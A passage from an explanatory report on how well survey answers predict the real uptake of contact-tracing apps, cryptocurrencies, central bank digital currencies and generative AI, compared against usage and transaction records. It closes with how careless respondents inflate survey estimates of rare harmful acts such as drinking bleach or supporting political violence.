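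The researchers also tested ways to increase uptake. Videos that explained the app or appealed to people's motives had very little effect, while payments of a few euros increased uptake strongly. This suggests that most non-users were not firmly opposed to the app. Many had probably not got around to installing it, or saw too little benefit to bother. But the participants had let a research company track their phones, so they were unlikely to be very worried about privacy, and the same payments might have increased uptake less among other people.

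In October 2020 the French government replaced its contact-tracing app with a new version, and in 2021 it added a place to store proof of vaccination or a negative test. People soon needed this proof to enter restaurants and many other venues, and downloads rose into the tens of millions. By then the total was a poor measure of how willing people were to take part in contact tracing, because they had a stronger reason to install the app, whatever they thought of its original purpose.

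## Cryptocurrency and digital money: survey answers against transaction records

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital assets that people can hold or send to each other without a bank. Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of transfers, so researchers can sometimes check what people say about their use of bitcoin against what they did. Unlike a genetic test or a contact-tracing app, bitcoin can double or halve in price within months, which changes how many people want it.

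The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), regularly surveys the public about cryptocurrency. In its *Cryptoassets consumer research 2025 (Wave 6)*, 62% of people who owned or had owned cryptocurrency called it a risk they were prepared to take. People who had never bought any most often said this was because they didn't understand it (22%) or thought it was too risky (17%).

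### How many people own cryptocurrency

Official surveys in three countries have tracked ownership for several years:

| Year | Canada: owned bitcoin | UK: owned any cryptocurrency | US: used or held any cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.9% | | |
| 2017 | 5.0% | | |
| 2019 | | 3.9% | |
| 2021 | | 4% | 12% |
| 2022 | | 10% | 10% |
| 2023 | 10% | | 7% |
| 2024 | | 12% | 8% |
| 2025 | | 8% | 10% |

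Balutel, Felt and Rusu (2025) report the latest Canadian figure in *Canadian Bitcoin Ownership in 2023*. The US figures come from the Federal Reserve's annual household survey, as listed in *Crypto Adoption Statistics in the US 2026*.

Awareness grew much faster than ownership. In Canada, the share of people who had heard of bitcoin rose from 64% in 2016 to 85% in December 2017, days before the price peaked. In the UK, awareness of cryptocurrency has been above 90% since 2022 while ownership has risen and then fallen, so awareness no longer helps forecast ownership there.

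Between 2022 and 2024, cryptocurrency ownership rose in the UK and fell in the US, and the next year both trends reversed, even though bitcoin's price is the same in both countries. UK ownership had fallen to 8% by August 2025, when bitcoin was trading near its record price. Some people with small holdings may have left the market, since the FCA found that holdings of £100 or less had become less common among owners. In Canada, a 2025 survey by the Ontario Securities Commission found that ownership and optimism had both risen, according to the law firm WeirFoulds.

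### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of cryptocurrency ownership in Austria for 2019 to 2023 range from 1.3% to 7%. The most careful one is in *Crypto assets in Austria* (Fessler and Weber, 2025), which used face-to-face interviews with 2,849 households chosen at random from a list of addresses. It estimates that 3.0% of individuals owned cryptocurrency in 2023 and that 3.9% of households included an owner.

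A YouGov online survey of Austrians produced a far higher figure, partly because it also counted former owners of cryptocurrency. Fessler and Weber calculate that if former owners explained the whole difference, five people would have left the market for every one still in it. They think it more likely that the online panel attracted too many owners. Members of such panels volunteer, and people comfortable with technology are more likely both to volunteer and to own cryptocurrency. Adjusting the sample to match the population's age and sex cannot fully correct for this.

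The FCA also uses a YouGov panel, and warns that leaving out people who are not online may inflate its figures. That error alone is probably small. *Crypto assets in Austria* (2024), an earlier paper from Austria's central bank, cites official figures showing that 6% of Austrians had not used the internet for several months. If 10% of everyone else owned cryptocurrency and none of that 6% did, the rate for the whole population would be 9.4%. Differences between internet users who join panels and those who don't are a larger problem.

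The FCA's change of survey method shows how hard it is to separate growth from measurement error. In December 2018 it interviewed people face to face and found that 3% had ever bought cryptocurrency. A year later it switched to the online panel and found that 5.35% owned or had owned some. *Cryptoasset consumer research 2020* (English, Tomova and Levene, 2020) reported an increase of about 1.2 million people, but part of that may have come from the change of method.

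Company records have different flaws. Licensed cryptocurrency firms in Austria reported about 300,000 customers in 2023, or 3.2% of the population. This is close to Fessler and Weber's 3.0%, but the count includes customers who had sold everything and leaves out Austrians who used foreign firms. It may also count someone with accounts at two firms twice. Counting blockchain addresses would be worse, because one owner can control many addresses. A single Salvadoran wallet service, for example, had more than 142,000.

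The answer also depends on what counts as adoption. In the UK, 8% of adults owned cryptocurrency in 2025, but the FCA's counts imply that about 13% had ever owned it, which is closer to a measure of uptake. Using cryptocurrency as money is much rarer than holding it. In the 2025 US survey, 9% of adults had bought or held it as an investment, 2% had paid for something with it and 1% had sent it to friends or family. English and colleagues found that almost half of past and present UK owners had never used their cryptocurrency for anything.

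### Plans to buy and later ownership

The FCA's *Cryptoassets* (2019) reports that 7% of people in the 2018 UK survey who had never bought cryptocurrency said they would definitely or probably do so. Only one in 100 said "definitely", according to the FCA's *Consumer attitudes and awareness of cryptoassets*. Since 97% of the sample had never bought any, the combined 7% was equivalent to nearly 7% of all adults.

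A year later, the share who had ever owned cryptocurrency was 2.35 percentage points higher. Even if all of that increase was real, it was about a third of the increase expected from people's stated plans. By 2025, seven years after the survey, the share was about 10 points above its original level, which was more than expected from those plans. The question about plans set no date, so neither result shows that people wrongly predicted their own behavior.

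If both surveys are roughly right, at least a third of the people who bought after 2018 had not planned to, or were too young to be asked. Many could not have planned to, because 58% of the 2018 sample had never heard of cryptocurrency.

Two Austrian surveys are easier to compare because both used face-to-face interviews with random samples. Stix (2019) found in *Ownership and purchase intention of crypto-assets* that 1.5% of Austrians owned cryptocurrency in 2018 and another 1% had sold theirs. About 5% were "potential adopters", a group Stix describes once as non-owners who intended to buy and once as including current and past owners. By 2023, ownership had risen by 1.5 points to 3.0%. That increase is less than a third of the planned purchases under the first description and about three-fifths under the second. The number of buyers must have been higher than the increase, because some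 sold again before 2023.

Stix also found that intentions to buy were strongest among people who expected to make a profit and people who thought cryptocurrency had advantages for payments. Most potential adopters believed both, yet about half of existing owners had never paid for anything with it. In 2023, Fessler and Weber found that hardly any owners planned to use it for payments. Owners' most common reasons for holding it were investment or speculation (40%), curiosity (24%) and following a trend (16%). So some of the 2018 intentions seem to have been based on a belief about payments that later owners did not share.

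Expectations of profit can change even faster. The share of UK owners who said they had had a positive experience and were likely to buy more rose from 41% in the 2020 survey to 53% in 2021, according to CMS Law-Now (2021). Bitcoin's price more than quadrupled between December 2019 and early 2021. The question combines past experience with future plans, so some owners may have agreed mainly because they had made money. But the answers do not always follow the price, since the figure fell from 53% in 2024 to 47% in 2025.

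Manski's bounds exclude shocks such as a price crash. A survey taken during a boom can record honest intentions that few people will still hold a few months later, and a larger sample would not fix this. Asking people whether they would buy at several prices, as Cherkas and colleagues did for genome tests, would help less with bitcoin. Many people buy it because they expect its price to rise, so a lower price can make it less attractive.

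Questions about regulation are also hard to turn into forecasts. In the FCA's *Cryptoassets consumer research 2024*, 26% of non-users said they would be more likely to buy if the market were regulated. Someone whose chance of buying rises from 1% to 2% could truthfully give that answer. In the roughly ten months before the August 2025 survey, about 0.7% of UK adults bought cryptocurrency for the first time. The market was still largely unregulated, so this does not show that the 26% were wrong.

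The FCA's 2025 questionnaire included a better question, which separated people who planned to buy within six months or a year from those who would only consider it later. A follow-up survey of the same people could show how many in each group bought.

### El Salvador's Chivo wallet

In September 2021, El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. Unlike most legal tender laws, its law required every business to accept bitcoin as payment. The government also launched Chivo Wallet, a phone app for holding and sending bitcoin and US dollars, the country's official currency since 2001. Citizens who downloaded the app could receive $30 in bitcoin, which was less than MIT students each received in 2014 but worth almost four days' minimum wage for a farm worker. Transfers, currency conversion and withdrawals from Chivo cash machines were free, and drivers who paid with the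 app got cheaper fuel.

Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2022), in *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*, interviewed 1,800 households face to face in February 2022, because an online or phone survey would have missed people without the equipment needed to use the app.

| What people had done | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Heard of Chivo | 68% |
| Tried to download it | 53% |
| Kept using it after spending the bonus | about 20% |
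| Kept using it for bitcoin | under 10% |
| Received money from abroad through it, in dollars | 8% |
| Paid taxes through it | 5% |
| Received money from abroad through it, in bitcoin | 3% |

The bonus was the main reason people gave for downloading the Chivo app. About 40% of downloads took place in the first month, and almost none in early 2022. More than 60% of early downloaders made no transaction after spending their bonus, according to the NBER's *El Salvador’s Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*. Even among people who kept using Chivo, the typical user neither sent nor received bitcoin payments in a given month. A small group of very active users made many of the transactions. They were mostly young, educated men with bank accounts, although the government had hoped to reach people without them.

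Making bitcoin legal tender changed little about how people paid. Only about 20% of businesses accepted it, although the law required all of them to, and 11.4% had made a sale in it. Of those, 88% converted the money into dollars. Just 1.45% of remittances arrived through digital wallets in March 2022, according to official figures. People who knew of the app but had not tried to download it mostly said that they preferred cash or did not trust the system.

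Most of these figures are self-reported, though Alvarez and colleagues partly checked them against the blockchain. The blockchain records transfers between Chivo and outside wallets but generally not payments between two Chivo users. The survey answers implied that between $221,000 and $334,000 in bitcoin flowed into Chivo each day, and the blockchain showed about $245,000. The match may be partly luck, because only about 2% of adults, or some 36 people in a sample this size, made such transfers. The blockchain also showed activity peaking between October and December 2021 and then falling sharply, as the survey suggested.

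Alvarez and colleagues also asked how large a bonus people needed to download the app. The median answer was $20, and some people needed none. But the median respondent would pay only $1 to withdraw $100 from a Chivo machine and five cents to convert bitcoin into dollars, far less than other providers charge. The researchers conclude that people would not use the wallet without subsidies. People usually overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, and this bias strengthens the conclusion.

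### What friends do

A payment app is more useful when more of a person's friends have it. Alvarez and colleagues found that people whose close friends and relatives had all downloaded Chivo were 25 percentage points more likely to have tried to download it than people with none who had. People whose friends all used it regularly were about 31 points more likely to keep using it after spending the bonus.

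To separate this effect from that of hearing about the app, the researchers left out people who had learned of it from friends or family. The results barely changed without controls for age, education and other characteristics, which the researchers take as evidence that similarity between friends does not explain the results. But the true effect could be smaller, because friends may also share an interest in technology that the survey did not measure, and some respondents may have persuaded their friends to join.

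If friends do influence adoption, a person asked before launch whether they will use a payment app has to guess what others will do. When most people guess too high, the errors do not cancel out. Those who join find few people to pay and stop using the app, which gives their friends less reason to stay. When an app catches on, people who said no may join because everyone they know has. Discounting survey answers based on earlier products will work poorly if those products were equally useful to people whose friends did not have them.

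### Central bank digital currencies

A central bank digital currency is a digital form of a country's money, issued by its central bank. Unlike bitcoin, it keeps the same value as cash. Nigeria launched Africa's first, the eNaira, in October 2021. Nigerians downloaded 500,000 eNaira wallets in the first 25 days, according to Ledger Insights, but growth soon slowed. After a year, downloads equaled about 0.8% of the country's active bank accounts, according to MMS Plus' *98% eNaira wallets inactive, adoption slow*.

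Its headline figure is that 98.5% of wallets were unused, but BusinessDay explains that this refers to any given week, so some of those wallets may have been used at other times. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had counted about 14,000 transactions a week, equal to 1.5% of the number of wallets. Nigeria's central bank counted just over 700,000 transactions in the first year, and the IMF's figures imply about 930,000 wallets. So at least about a quarter of the wallets had never been used, and the share was probably much higher, because some people must have made several payments. The number of downloads was a poor guide to use, as it was for Chivo.

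The Bahamas launched its own digital currency, the Sand Dollar, a year before Nigeria, and it too has seen little use. The European Central Bank has not yet issued a digital euro, so people surveyed about whether they would use it have to imagine its features and popularity. Chivo's record suggests that forecasters should ask separately about opening a wallet and paying with it regularly, and ask what people would use it for that their bank card does not already cover.

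Ree (2023), in *Nigeria's eNaira, One Year After*, argues that Nigeria needs a coordinated push to escape low adoption, because a payment system becomes more useful as more people join. El Salvador made such a push with its Chivo app, offering a bonus and free transfers and legally requiring acceptance of bitcoin, but most people who downloaded the app stopped using it. Bitcoin's reputation may have put some of them off, but Chivo also let them pay in dollars, which they already used every day.

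## Generative AI: survey answers against usage logs

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to a request. The best known, ChatGPT, reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Since then, pollsters and government agencies have repeatedly asked people and firms about AI, and researchers can check some of the answers against automatic usage logs.

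### Worrying about AI and using it anyway

Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* describes a June 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Only 11% expected AI to increase job opportunities in their field over the next five years, so at least 46% used AI without expecting that benefit. Brookings also cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which 56% of adults used AI tools, though YouGov's headline was that Americans were growing more skeptical about AI's effects.

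People can have negative views of AI and still use it without contradicting themselves. Someone who dislikes AI companies or thinks AI will destroy jobs is judging an industry or its effect on the economy. Whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe is a separate decision, and refusing would not save anyone's job. Some people may use AI because they are worried about falling behind their colleagues. By the matching principle, general opinions about AI should be poor predictors of who uses it.

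Changes in people's own use are better evidence of refusal. In the Brookings survey, about 40% of respondents used AI more than they had a year earlier and 4% used it less. People aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to cut back, at 11%, but Brookings suggests this may be because more of them were already using AI.

At work, the employer's attitude may matter more than the worker's. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that 43% of US workers and 32% of workers in six European countries used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. Workers were much more likely to use it if their firms encouraged them to or provided the tools. Differences in encouragement, age, occupation, industry and similar factors accounted statistically for nearly all of the gap between the US and Europe. This does not prove that encouragement causes use, because firms may also encourage AI because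 their workers already use it. But a poll that asks workers only how they feel about AI would miss a strong predictor of use.

Comparing countries' attitudes can also give the wrong prediction of which one uses a technology more. *Embracing gen AI* (Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from 2024 and found that Italians were more optimistic than Americans about what generative AI would do for their well-being and finances. Yet 36.4% of Americans had used it in the past year, compared with 31.0% of Italians. Italy has an older population and fewer graduates, and older people and non-graduates use AI less. After adjustment for age, sex, education and employment, Americans were 4.7 percentage points less likely than similar Italians to have used it, as the attitudes would suggest. Some of that difference may come from timing, because the Italian survey took place about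 six months after the American one, when use was growing fast.

### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey allows an unusually direct test of expectations about AI use. The survey goes to about 200,000 firms every two weeks and has included questions about AI since September 2023. One question asks whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks, and another asks whether the respondent thinks the firm will be using it during the next six months. Both questions describe the activity in the same words, and the second asks for an expectation rather than an intention, so a forecaster can compare the share of firms expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later.

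| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months | Used AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| Later in 2025 | 13.7% | unknown |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 20% to 21% |

In the first forecast, reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), firms expected the share of firms using AI to rise by 1.2 percentage points, from 5.4% to 6.6%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was about 5.7% in September 2024. The rise was therefore about 0.3 points, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the firms' forecast.

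The forecast from the start of 2025 was much better. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, shows that firms' expectations started to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old pace. Use began to grow faster about six months later, a change that extending the existing trend would have missed.

Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, describe a learning curve. AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the expected rate. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, which summarizes their paper, firms' forecasts were on average within two percentage points of the outcome, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. A two-point error is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but it would have been more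 than half of the 3.7% that used it in September 2023.

Firms may have learned to judge their plans better, but forecasting also gets easier as more firms use AI, because a firm that already uses it can safely expect to continue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% expected to be using it within six months, so the expected increase was only about four points. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 19.8% in early May, and the trade site TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole. The actual increase was therefore roughly half to three-quarters of what firms expected.

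The 13.7% forecast, reported in ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, can't be checked against an outcome because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question covered AI use "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used AI only to write advertisements or sort their accounts. The new one covers use "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that 10% of firms were using AI in September 2025 by the old definition and 17.3% in early November by the new one. The rewording probably accounts for most of that seven-point jump, which was nearly twice the growth over the whole previous year. Someone who compared the 13.7% with the figures for 2026 would wrongly conclude that firms had been too cautious in their forecasts.

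The wording matters at least as much in Europe, where an official survey asks firms about using AI in production and about using it for any purpose. Bick and colleagues found that the share using it for any purpose was five times the share using it in production. They think the new American question still undercounts AI use.

When 9% of firms said they expected to use AI, Manski's bounds allowed actual use to be anywhere from 4.5% to 54.5%, so the match in 2025 was closer than the bounds required. But as in the second invented town, matching totals don't show that the firms that expected to use AI were the ones that did. Goldschlag and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared totals. The Census Bureau surveys each firm every 12 weeks for a year, so it could compare a firm's forecast with its answer 24 weeks later.

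The share of firms that use AI is also a poor guide to the share of workers who do. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. The largest firms use AI most, and they employ more than half of all workers despite making up less than 1% of firms.

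### Why people took up AI faster than their answers suggested

In February 2024, US adults rated how likely they were to use generative AI over the next year on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7. The average was 2.7 for their jobs, 3.1 for leisure and 2.9 for education. By November 2024, about 31% of US workers were using it for their jobs, and a year later 41% were.

An average answer of 2.7 does not predict how many people will use AI. The average would also have been 2.7 if 72% of people had chosen 1 and 28% had chosen 7, and then more than a quarter would have been nearly certain to use it. If the question had asked for a percentage chance, as Juster and Manski recommended, researchers could have compared the average answer directly with later use.

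Still, there are good reasons to expect people to underestimate how soon they will use a chatbot. Chatbots were free to try and needed only a phone or a computer, so few of the obstacles that stopped people from taking genetic tests applied. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people given a chatbot used it more often than people who only imagined the tasks said they would. Adopting AI took more work for firms. Bonney and colleagues found that many firms using AI had trained staff, changed how they worked or bought cloud services, which may be why firms initially expected to adopt AI faster than they did.

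The products also improved quickly, so people's reasons for not using them went out of date. In early 2024, the most common reason firms gave for having no plans to use AI was that it did not apply to their business. A firm could reasonably believe this about the AI it knew then and be wrong about the models that came out a year later. More careful questions can't correct for this, because respondents know no more than anyone else about products that do not exist yet.

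Many people also started using AI without deciding to, because technology companies added it to search engines, phones and office software they already used. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025 and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. They could do this without intending to use AI, so no question about intentions could have predicted it.

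People often don't notice when they use AI features built into other products. Brookings cites a Gallup study from late 2024 in which about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features each week, but only 36% realized that these products used AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their own figures as a lower bound, since someone who reads an AI summary above their search results may not count that as using AI. Whether to include such people in uptake figures depends on the forecast. Counting them matters to an energy company planning for data centers, but it does little to help predict how many people will ask a chatbot to do something.

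### What logs add to self-reports

Browsing records can make AI use look either widespread or rare. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, collected web histories covering more than 14 million site visits and found that AI-related sites made up less than 1% of most people's browsing, according to PsyPost. This is compatible with Pew's six in ten, because Pew counted people who saw AI at least once in a month and the Davis team counted visits. Share of visits is also a poor measure of how much people rely on AI. An hour-long chatbot conversation may count as one visit, while ten minutes of shopping can produce dozens, and web histories usually miss use in phone apps.

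The Davis researchers turned to browsing histories because people tend to misjudge or misremember how often they use technology. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with anonymized ChatGPT histories that users had donated. Voncken concluded that self-reports were nonetheless a workable guide to how much people used ChatGPT, but that logs showed better how they used it and what for. Surveys easily missed one-line exchanges, for instance. Voncken compared groups and did not link each person's answers to their logs, so the thesis can't show whether heavy users knew they were heavy users.

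In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) linked individuals' survey answers to their usage logs. Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude ranked the ways they used AI for personal questions, then uploaded their chat histories. An AI model sorted the 140,834 messages into types.

Cheng and colleagues examined whether people asked AI to judge for them or to help them judge. Someone who has received a curt text message might ask whether the sender is angry, or ask for several ways to read the message. The researchers call the first using AI as an oracle. Asking AI to make a decision or write a personal message from scratch also counts as oracle use, while asking it to list options or polish a draft does not. The study included four uses of each kind.

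Participants underestimated how often they asked AI for judgments. When one of these "oracle" uses was among a participant's three most frequent in the logs, the participant had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Across the group, asking AI to make or approve a decision was the most common use in the logs but third in the self-reports. Asking it to lay out the considerations without giving a verdict was second to last in the logs but second in the self-reports. Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing among eight uses.

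Some of the mismatch may have arisen because participants understood the categories differently from the AI model that did the sorting. The model agreed with each of two human judges on a little under three-quarters of a test sample. When participants saw the results, 51 of the 52 accepted them as accurate. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who often defer to AI may also defer to its description of them. About two-thirds were surprised, including one who wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

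The same participants' preferences also differed from their behavior. When asked how they wanted AI to respond to personal questions, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusions, 6 leaned toward being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two. Yet when they asked AI about their own or other people's feelings, or about who was in the right, they mostly asked for a verdict. Nearly half (23) said they used AI more than they would like. After seeing their results, 19 said they would ask for fewer judgments, but Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did.

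The participants were not typical users. Of 932 people who started the first survey, 139 used AI enough to qualify, and only 52 of those donated their chat histories. People with something embarrassing in their chats were probably the least likely to donate them, so the gap between self-reports and logs could be larger among people who didn't donate.

Logs from the AI companies cover far more people, but each covers only one company's customers. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, notes that 36% of the use Anthropic analyzed was for coding, compared with 4.2% at OpenAI. The difference is partly because Anthropic's category included mathematics, and probably partly because its models had a reputation for coding. A forecaster with only one company's logs would have been badly wrong about what people in general use AI for. The logs also leave out people who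 opted out or were not logged in, and the companies decide what to publish.

### Embarrassment and the peer question

Cheng and colleagues' participants mostly seem not to have noticed what they were doing, but other people know that they use AI and don't want to admit it. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas investigated whether embarrassment could explain why surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and then about other students'.

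About 60% of the students surveyed said they used AI, while about 90% said the average student did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the median student thought others used AI four or five days a week, while students most often reported using it zero or one day themselves.

Imas believes the true share of users is much closer to 90% than to 60%, for two reasons. Imas has seen ChatGPT open on students' laptops while walking through classrooms. Also, when the researchers showed the gap to a separate group of students and asked what caused it, most said people did not want to admit to using AI. According to The Hechinger Report, some in that group said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one thought students were afraid of expulsion.

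If the students were asked whether the *average* student uses AI, as The Hechinger Report describes it, the 90% agreement shows only that they were confident most of their peers used it, not how many did. If exactly 60% used AI, for example, the average student would be a user, and every student could correctly say so without anyone lying about their own use.

The frequency answers are better evidence that something is wrong, but they don't show which answer is wrong. Students see and hear about their classmates' AI use, and the heaviest users are the most visible. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex, so answers about peers can be far too high. The students who explained the gap were also guessing about other people and could have been misled in the same way. One of them argued that a small number of heavy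 users made everyone else think most students relied on AI.

The 60% is probably a minimum, since a student at a university where many teachers forbid AI has little reason to claim falsely to use it. The peer answers suggest whether people understate or overstate their own use, but they don't set a maximum. At work, the bias could be the opposite. Imas expects that employees whose bosses want them to use AI may exaggerate their use, and so report more for themselves than for their colleagues. Allen thinks the bias in business surveys may already have reversed. When generative AI was new and companies were worried about security, people had a reason to hide their use, but senior managers may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. A correction based on students in 2025 could therefore make a forecast about office workers worse.

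A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive behavior is without asking people about their peers or making anyone admit to it. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them, then give a second group the same list with one sensitive statement added. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found AI cheating to be almost three times as common as direct questions had suggested. This supports Imas's view that students hide their use, at least where the use is forbidden. But the method gives only a group-level estimate, so it can't identify which students are hiding something. Imas concedes that without records of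 what students do on their own computers, nobody can be sure how many of them use AI.

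## Surveys that ask people whether they would do harm

Students who hide their use of AI make survey estimates of it too low. When the question is about serious harm, a few careless answers can make the estimate far too high, because so few people would really cause such harm.

### Why most yes answers about rare acts are false

Suppose a survey asks 100,000 adults whether they would commit some harmful act, and one in 1,000 would. Of those 100 people, 80 say yes. Of the other 99,900, 3% also say yes because they misread the question, clicked without reading or thought it would be funny. These 2,997 people are false positives, so only 80 of the 3,077 people who said yes, or 2.6%, would commit the act.

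The survey estimate would be that 3.1% of adults would commit the act, about 31 times the true figure. The survey would still rank people very well by risk, since those who said yes would be more than 100 times as likely to act as those who said no. But among the people who said yes, a forecaster could not tell the 80 who would act from the 2,997 who would not.

More honesty would barely help, since only 3.2% of the yeses would have been real even if all 100 had admitted it. The base rate, or how common the behavior is, matters most. With the original error rates and an act that 10% of people would commit, three-quarters of the yeses would be real. For half of them to be real when the base rate is one in 1,000, no more than about one in 1,250 of the people who would not commit the act could answer yes by mistake.

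False positives also hide changes in the number of people willing to act. If that number doubled from 100 to 200, the share saying yes would rise only from 3.08% to 3.15%, too little for any ordinary survey to detect.

An error rate of 3% is realistic. In a 1973 study of drug use, 4% of respondents said they had taken a drug that the researchers had made up. According to the NZ Herald, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Siskind named such figures the "Lizardman's Constant", after a poll in which 4% of respondents said shape-shifting lizard people controlled the world. The rate varies, however. In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that 4% to 30% of respondents on online panels are problematic, and in some studies half the participants were inattentive.

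### The people who said they drank bleach

In May 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked an online panel what they had done to avoid COVID-19. About 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, and the same share reported doing so with soapy water and with household cleaner. Four percent of US adults is about 10 million people.

Litman and colleagues repeated the survey that summer with 600 people and then 688 more, using the same questions and the same panel provider. To catch careless answers, they added items that asked respondents to pick the word most closely related to another word, and questions with only one possible answer, such as whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack or ate concrete for its iron. In the second sample, anyone who reported a dangerous practice also had to say whether they had really done it or had ticked the box by mistake,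 and whether they had done it on purpose.

Litman and colleagues found that every report of swallowing a cleaning product came from someone who failed these checks, which left them with no evidence that anyone had drunk cleaning products to prevent COVID-19. Official records also fit a figure much lower than 4%. US poison centers took 28,158 calls about disinfectants in the first three months of 2020, about 3,100 more than in the same months of 2019, and half of the calls were about children under five.

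The survey can't show that nobody did it. Even if all 1,288 respondents had answered carefully, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, or more than half a million adults. A sample this size can show that 4% is wrong but can't measure the real rate.

In a US study of teenagers, 253 wrote on a questionnaire that they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who later met them in person could confirm only two of these answers, which is less than 1% and a smaller share than in the invented example.

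Asking two questions instead of one would remove most false positives if the errors were independent. A 3% error rate on each would leave only 0.09% of people wrongly saying yes to both. But the same people tend to make both errors. In the 1973 study, people who reported the invented drug were much more likely to report real ones, and Litman and colleagues note that problematic respondents on online panels lean toward "yes". A second question therefore helps most when it can expose a false answer, as the question about the fatal heart attack does.

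### How many Americans support political violence

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, news reports often cited surveys that put Americans' support for political violence at 8% to 40%. Many of these surveys used a question by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, which asked how much people felt it was justified for their own party to use violence to advance its goals. The possible answers ranged from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted all four answers above "not at all" as support.

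Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, argue that this design counts careless answers as support. Someone who picks an answer at random has a four in five chance of appearing to support violence. In one of their experiments, 31% of respondents failed a simple attention check. If nobody supported violence and that 31% answered at random, the survey would still show about 25% support.

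Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with 4,904 people in 2021. In three of them, respondents read a short news story about an attack. One version described a driver hitting political opponents with a car and another a politically motivated murder. Respondents then had to name the state where the attack happened, and the researchers called those who could not "disengaged". Before reading the story, everyone answered a version of the Kalmoe-Mason question with a neutral option added.

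| Attack in the story | General question, everyone | General question, engaged only | This attack was justified, engaged only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driven into opponents | 32% | 21% | 12% |
| Murder | 29% | 26% | 4% |
| Murder, on a different panel | 23% | 19% | 6% |

Between 28% and 38% of disengaged respondents called the political attacks justified. Westwood and colleagues estimated that support for political violence was no higher than 6.86%, even on generous assumptions about what these respondents really thought. The median of their own estimates was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% for published estimates.

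In the table, removing disengaged people lowered the general figure by 3 or 4 points, and asking about a specific murder lowered it by another 13 to 22. The second drop reflects more than the removal of error, because the two questions measure approval of different acts. A person who thinks of "violence" as a scuffle at a protest can sincerely support it and reject murder. The matching principle therefore suggests that a forecaster worried about murder should ask about it specifically.

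Careless answers distorted the differences between groups as well as the overall level of support for violence. On the original question, support was 82 percentage points higher among people with the most aggressive personalities than among those with the least aggressive. The difference was 67 points among engaged respondents, and 20 points when the question concerned a specific act. Careless respondents were more likely to tick high answers on both scales, which made the link between aggression and support for violence look stronger than it was.

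Kalmoe and Mason replied in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* that Westwood and colleagues were attacking a position they did not hold. They say their own book already shows how much support depends on the question, with violent answers ranging from 1% for people's own aggressive political acts to 80% for the American Revolution. They also criticize the attention test because the name of a state is a trivial detail in a 100-word passage, and Westwood and colleagues' own appendix gave the wrong states for some of the stories. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to support violence, so excluding everyone who fails the test may remove sincere supporters.

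In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues reply that their upper estimate allows for these people, so they did not simply discard them, and that other researchers reached the same result with a different attention test. They also point out that when Kalmoe and Mason asked supporters what "violence" they had in mind, the answers ranged from property crime to assault, and some had not been thinking of violence at all.

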